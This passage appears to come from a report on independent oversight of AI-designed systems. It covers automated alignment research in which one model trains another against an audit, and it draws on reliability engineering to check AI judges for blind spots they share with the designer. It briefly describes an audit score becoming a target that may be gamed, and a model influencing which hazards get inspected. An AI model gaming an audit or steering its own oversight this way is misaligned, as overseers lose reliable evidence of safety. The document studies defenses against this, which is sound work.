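Chen, Wen and Kirchner also applied the method to a much more capable system. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet could change the model only by creating training data. It tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

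These percentages are less independent than the results for the small models. Petri was previously a final test that nobody had selected on, but here its scores guided the search. The 65 percent is the best of more than 50 results on the audit that Sonnet was trying to pass, so it may partly reflect luck or a weakness in the audit. It also covers only the ten behaviours the audit measured, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say it doesn't directly apply to the model's overall alignment.

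A final test can easily become a target, because a good audit is also a useful guide to improvement. Perkin-Elmer's staff could have used the lens-only null corrector this way. If they had polished Hubble's mirror until it passed tests with both instruments, they would have learned about the fault in the main instrument, but they would then have needed a third to check for errors that the first two shared.

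### Hazards without a benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider their task comparatively safe to automate because they can use a benchmark to check whether a correction has worked. They warn that the results may not apply to research that is harder to supervise. They also expect some failures to have no benchmark, either because the failures are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The research agents would then have no score to improve, and a high score on other benchmarks would not measure the hazard.

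They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Humans would then still choose what to inspect, and although they may have blind spots of their own, they wouldn't get them from the agents. They also suggest training a model to forecast new failures in the next generation of systems from failures in earlier ones. Researchers could use the forecasts to decide which evaluations to write first.

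Such a forecaster could find hazards that people had overlooked, and researchers could test it on past generations, where they already know what went wrong. But it would also let a model influence what gets inspected. If a laboratory built the forecaster from the same model as its research agents, any failure the model couldn't anticipate would be missing from both the agents' plans and the list of things to test.

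## Making the safety check independent of the design

To catch a world model's blind spots, a company needs a judge that doesn't share them. No available judge is completely independent, since even a human engineer may have learned from the same textbooks as the model. But some judges share far fewer causes of error with the model than others.

### What each judge shares with the designer

Suppose a predictor has recommended the design of an agent, and the company is deciding how to check it. The main options are:

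| Judge | Causes of shared error it can remove | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh run of the same model | Some slips, and the influence of the earlier conversation | The model's theories, data and training method |
| A model retrained on the same data | Chance results of one training run | Gaps in the data and weaknesses of the method |
| A model with different data and methods | Gaps peculiar to one dataset or method | Hazards missing from both datasets |
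| Human experts | Gaps in what the model learned | Assumptions common in the profession, and anything the experts take from the model |
| A physical experiment | Wrong predictions about whatever it measures | The choice of what to test and measure |
| A formal proof | Mistakes in reasoning from the assumptions | The assumptions themselves |

Running the same model again takes little compute, but it would repeat the 0.11 percent estimate for the battery agent. Retraining could help if the first search had missed a theory by chance. It would help less if the data covered only single batteries, because the new model, like the first, would have to work out the behaviour of large fleets from general physics.

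A model from another developer offers more protection, and checkers from another model family gave the largest gains in the experiments on checking answers. But two developers may have trained on much the same public text about home batteries. The company can infer very little from different brand names, so it needs to know what data and methods went into each model.

Human experts can know things that no model has learned, but they can also share mistakes. Bishop describes the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote protection programs for a reactor. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five faults affected one program each and two affected a pair, so the teams had mostly filled the gaps in different ways. Experts who review a battery agent should probably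 write their own list of hazards before they read the predictor's, so that they don't repeat its omissions.

### Experiments on the real grid

An experiment has an advantage over the other judges because the grid's response doesn't depend on anyone's theory. Theories can still affect what the engineers decide to measure, as a simple model of the batteries illustrates. Let d be the distance between the signal and the level at which it would settle. If all the batteries react at once, each step changes d as follows:

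next d = −g × d

Suppose g, the strength of the fleet's reaction, is 1.5 for 50,000 batteries. A disturbance of 100 units becomes −150, then 225, then about −338, and keeps growing until protective equipment cuts the power. With 5,000 batteries, g is 0.15, so the same disturbance becomes −15, then about 2, and soon disappears.

A trial with 5,000 batteries would therefore be safe, and it would reveal the hazard if the engineers recorded the signal. The predictor's theories say that g is zero, so a swing to −15 would contradict them. The engineers could then multiply 0.15 by 10 to see the danger with the full fleet. But if they recorded only whether the trial caused a blackout, the agent would pass, and they might mistake that result for independent support.

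Experiments are also a poor way to confirm that accidents are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure. A short trial is much more useful for exposing a wrong assumption that has a large effect.

### What a proof assumes

A formal proof derives a conclusion from written assumptions through logical steps that a computer can check. Engineers could prove, for example, that the battery agent's code never orders a battery to exceed its rated power. To prove that the agent won't cause a blackout, they would also need equations for the grid. If those equations set g to zero, the proof could be valid but its conclusion false.

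Writing the proof makes the assumption easier to find, because a power engineer may notice that the equation for the signal has no term for the batteries. With the right equation, the engineers could also check the slower scheme that the predictor had rated as no safer. If only a fraction f of the batteries reacts at each step, the multiplier changes from −g to 1 − f(1 + g). When a tenth of the 50,000 batteries react at a time, the multiplier is 0.75, so every disturbance shrinks by a quarter per step.

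### A channel that may be perfect

Proof and simplicity can also make the benefit of a second safeguard easier to calculate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

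Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never cause a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let pB be the probability that B is not perfect. The argument then has four steps:

1. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so the system fails only if both fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
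3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever demand arrives. Learning that A failed on this demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect.

This gives an upper limit on the chance of failure:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect (pB), the limit is 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. The product rule is valid here, though it was wrong for two ordinary programs, because pB describes B as a whole. If pB were B's failure rate, the engineers would need to know the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, and they rarely do.

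The result assumes that pA and pB are known, and in practice they are only estimates. Assessors' doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

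They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, based on limits that British assessors place on such claims. With the same pA and pB, the total is about 0.00002. If better engineering reduced both pA and pB to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 0.00001, nearly all of it from C.

Other approaches relax some of these requirements. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found that assessors can "multiply the claims and add the doubts" even if their doubts are linked. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 percent sure that pB is too can be at least 85 percent sure that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", but still had to deal with linked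 beliefs.

A large neural network can't plausibly be perfect, so a second predictor couldn't serve as channel B. A small device that disconnects the batteries when the grid's frequency leaves a fixed range might qualify, if disconnecting them is always safe. But if the predictor chose the range, its blind spot could affect both the agent and the device. If C is 0.001, the limit rises to about 0.00101, roughly 100 times the simple product.

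The device also has to monitor the right thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, which stalled in 1997. Its monitoring equipment treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign that an electronic connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the equipment's automatic reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor followed its rule correctly, but the rule was based on the mistaken assumption that the aircraft would not roll that fast. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking such rules from the safety argument for the whole system rather than from the detailed requirements for a component, which often contain the faults.

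### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers present such arguments in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based explanation of why a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and concluded that high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. That argument required all its claims to be true. For example, if ten independent claims are each 95 percent certain, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

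Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed how much a second argument adds to confidence in a safety claim. They considered the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument is that the system has passed thousands of tests, and the other is that engineers have proved it matches its specification. The tests need an oracle, a way of deciding whether each output is correct. If the oracle is wrong, the tests may miss failures, and if the specification is wrong, engineers may prove that a bad system matches it. The same misunderstanding of what the system should do could make both the oracle and the specification wrong.

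In one of their examples, the specification has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the system passes both the proof and 4,602 tests. Given this evidence, the claim's remaining probability of being false depends on how the oracle behaves when the specification is wrong. The claim has a 0.022 percent chance of being false if the oracle is always right in those cases, and a 9.8 percent chance, more than 400 times higher, if the oracle is always wrong in them.

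Two further examples give these probabilities that the claim is false:

| Example | After the proof alone | After the tests alone | After both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second argument helps a lot | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Second argument helps a little | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |

In the second example, the oracle and the specification each have an 80 percent chance of being right, and there is a 10 percent chance that both are wrong. Adding the tests to the proof roughly halves the doubt, but adding the proof to the tests removes only about a sixth of it.

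In the first example, Littlewood and Wright give the covariance between the oracle's and the specification's correctness as 0.075, but the probabilities they list imply −0.075, which means the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong. Reversing the sign and keeping everything else the same raises their formula's result after both arguments from 4.5 percent to about 9 percent, which makes the example less encouraging.

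In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the engineers already have a proof, and about 20,000 successful tests raise confidence only from 67.018 to 67.025 percent. In another, confidence is 99.96 percent after the tests, and a successful proof lowers it to 96.7 percent. The assessors had given the system only about a 1 percent chance of being completely free of failures, so they expected a proof against a correct specification to fail. When the proof succeeded, the probability that the specification was wrong rose from about 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs the second example needs, and their simplifying assumptions may exaggerate the effect.

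The reasoning still applies to an agent that passes every test its designer wrote. When the battery agent passed all 10,000 of the predictor's scenarios, the engineers took this as evidence about the agent. If they had expected a new control program to fail at least a few difficult tests, the perfect score should also have made them suspect the tests.

### Independence in engineering standards

Standards for dangerous equipment already require some checks to be independent, and generally require more independence when a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a level according to how reliable it has to be. The table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows that as the level rises, the minimum requirement moves from an independent person to an independent department and then an independent organisation.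 Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* explains that a company can meet the requirement for an independent organisation with its own assessors if they have the necessary skills and are separate from the developers in management and resources.

DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, sets objectives for developers to meet. Some require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer, or a suitable tool, does the checking. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 33 of which require independence. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, it lists 26 objectives, 5 of which do.

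IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technically independent reviewers come from outside the development team and form their own understanding of the problem. Technical independence comes closest to what a company with a world model needs, because a safety department with its own manager and budget could still send all its questions to the model that designed the agent.

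There is little direct evidence on how much independent assessment contributes to safety. Littlewood and Rushby point to the good record of aircraft software developed under DO-178B, the version of the guidance before DO-178C. That record is evidence for the process as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of independence from the effects of careful design, testing and pilots who can recover from a fault. They also note that engineers usually know very little about how much any software practice improves reliability, even on average. DO-178C leaves much of the argument for its own effectiveness implicit, so a report from NASA's Explicate '78 project had to set that argument out.

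Hubble's quality inspectors reported to the project's manager, so organisational independence might have helped them. But the 737 MAX shows that such independence isn't enough when the regulator shares the designer's assumptions.

### When the independent judge is less capable

An independent judge can be useful even if it knows less than the predictor. It might be an older model, a small team of engineers or a crude simulator, and it could miss hazards that the predictor would catch.

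In the earlier hypothetical figures, the predictor missed 5 percent of unsafe designs outside its blind spot, but 33.5 percent of all its own unsafe designs. An independent judge that missed 20 percent of those designs would reduce false approvals from 0.67 to 0.4 percent of all designs, even though it would miss four times as many of the unsafe designs outside the predictor's blind spot. A judge that missed 40 percent would be worse than the predictor.

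The break-even point depends on β, the fraction of unsafe designs that come from the shared blind spot. If β were 0.04, about the average for pairs of components in US nuclear plants, the predictor would miss only 8.8 percent of its own unsafe designs, and few weaker judges could match that. The objection is therefore strong if shared blind spots are rare, but nobody knows how rare they are.

The company could also use both judges. Of 100,000 designs, 2,000 are unsafe, and the predictor wrongly approves 670 of them. A second check by a weaker, independent judge that misses half of all unsafe designs would leave 335, while a second run of the predictor would leave about 604. Even if the independent judge shared some of the predictor's assumptions and so missed 80 percent of the designs from the blind spot, 515 would remain.

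The drawback of the weaker judge is false alarms. If it rejects 10 percent of the safe designs, it raises 9,800 false alarms while catching 335 unsafe designs, or about 29 false alarms for each unsafe design caught. Engineers who have investigated 29 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next warning.

Designers sometimes build a system to ignore its independent safety check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was giving correct commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A simpler device monitored the fuel level independently, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since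 the main computers had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels more accurately. The investigators recommended that the simpler device should always be able to trigger a warning.

Whether a company should give a weak judge the same power depends on what happens after an alarm. Delaying a battery program's installation by a week does little harm compared with a regional blackout. Automatically disconnecting an agent that is already keeping a grid stable could be dangerous, so a monitor with that power needs a much lower rate of false alarms.

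The objection becomes harder to answer if an agent's design is too complicated for any independent judge to understand. Such a judge might miss nearly every flaw or reject every design. A simple monitor avoids part of this problem because it checks the agent's effects on things like the grid's frequency, not its code. But it protects only against harms that someone has thought to measure, and only if there is time to prevent them.

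### Measuring dependence with planted flaws

A company could estimate how much its judge's errors depend on its designer's by planting flaws in test designs. It would first need hazards missing from the predictor's theories, perhaps from physical trials or from accident reports published after its training. Developers could also remove every mention of a known hazard, such as synchronised loads, from the training data and train a copy of the model on the rest. For each hazard, engineers would build two similar designs, one safe and one containing the flaw.

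They would then ask the predictor, as designer, which of the two it recommends. In a separate conversation, they would ask it, as judge, whether the flawed design is safe. Suppose they do this with 400 pairs, and the predictor recommends the flawed design in 100. It approves the flawed design in 80 of those 100 but in only 20 of the other 300. Its overall miss rate, P(J), is 25 percent, but its miss rate when it recommended the flawed design, P(J | D), is 80 percent. An outside auditor who knew only the overall rate would greatly overrate the predictor as a check on its own recommendations.

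Follow-up questions could help distinguish slips from blind spots. If the judge finds the flaw when it has more time to reason, the mistake was a slip. If it finds the flaw only after an engineer adds a sentence describing the hazard, its theories probably lacked the hazard or gave it too little weight.

Planted flaws may differ from those that designers introduce by themselves, so the company should also compare judges on complete designs. Suppose two models each design many agents and then judge both sets, and a simulator based on physical measurements identifies the unsafe ones. The results might be:

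| Judge | Share of model A's unsafe designs missed | Share of model B's unsafe designs missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A | 34% | 12% |
| Model B | 15% | 30% |

Each model misses more of its own unsafe designs than of the other's, with average miss rates of 32 percent and 13.5 percent. B misses fewer of A's unsafe designs than of its own, which is the opposite of what we would expect if A's flaws were simply harder to see. With 200 unsafe designs in each set, the difference between A's two miss rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 20 in each set, the standard error is about 13 points, too large for a reliable comparison unless the effect is very strong.

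The closest precedent is a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software. According to Bishop, researchers modified early versions of the programs so they could switch on individual faults, then measured how often each pair of faults caused the programs to fail together. Some pairs coincided far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, and others far less often. An AI judge's errors could vary as widely, so the company should examine each type of hazard separately as well as the average.

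These tests can't establish β on their own, because engineers decide how many flaws to plant. The company would also need to know how often the predictor's real designs run into its blind spots. Engineers also can't plant a flaw based on a hazard that nobody knows about. Removing a known hazard from the training data only roughly imitates this situation, because traces of the hazard may remain in other documents. The model may also work out the hazard from general physics, which would be a good sign. Once developers have used the results to correct the model, they need new hazards for the next test, because the old ones can show only whether the model has learned those specific corrections.
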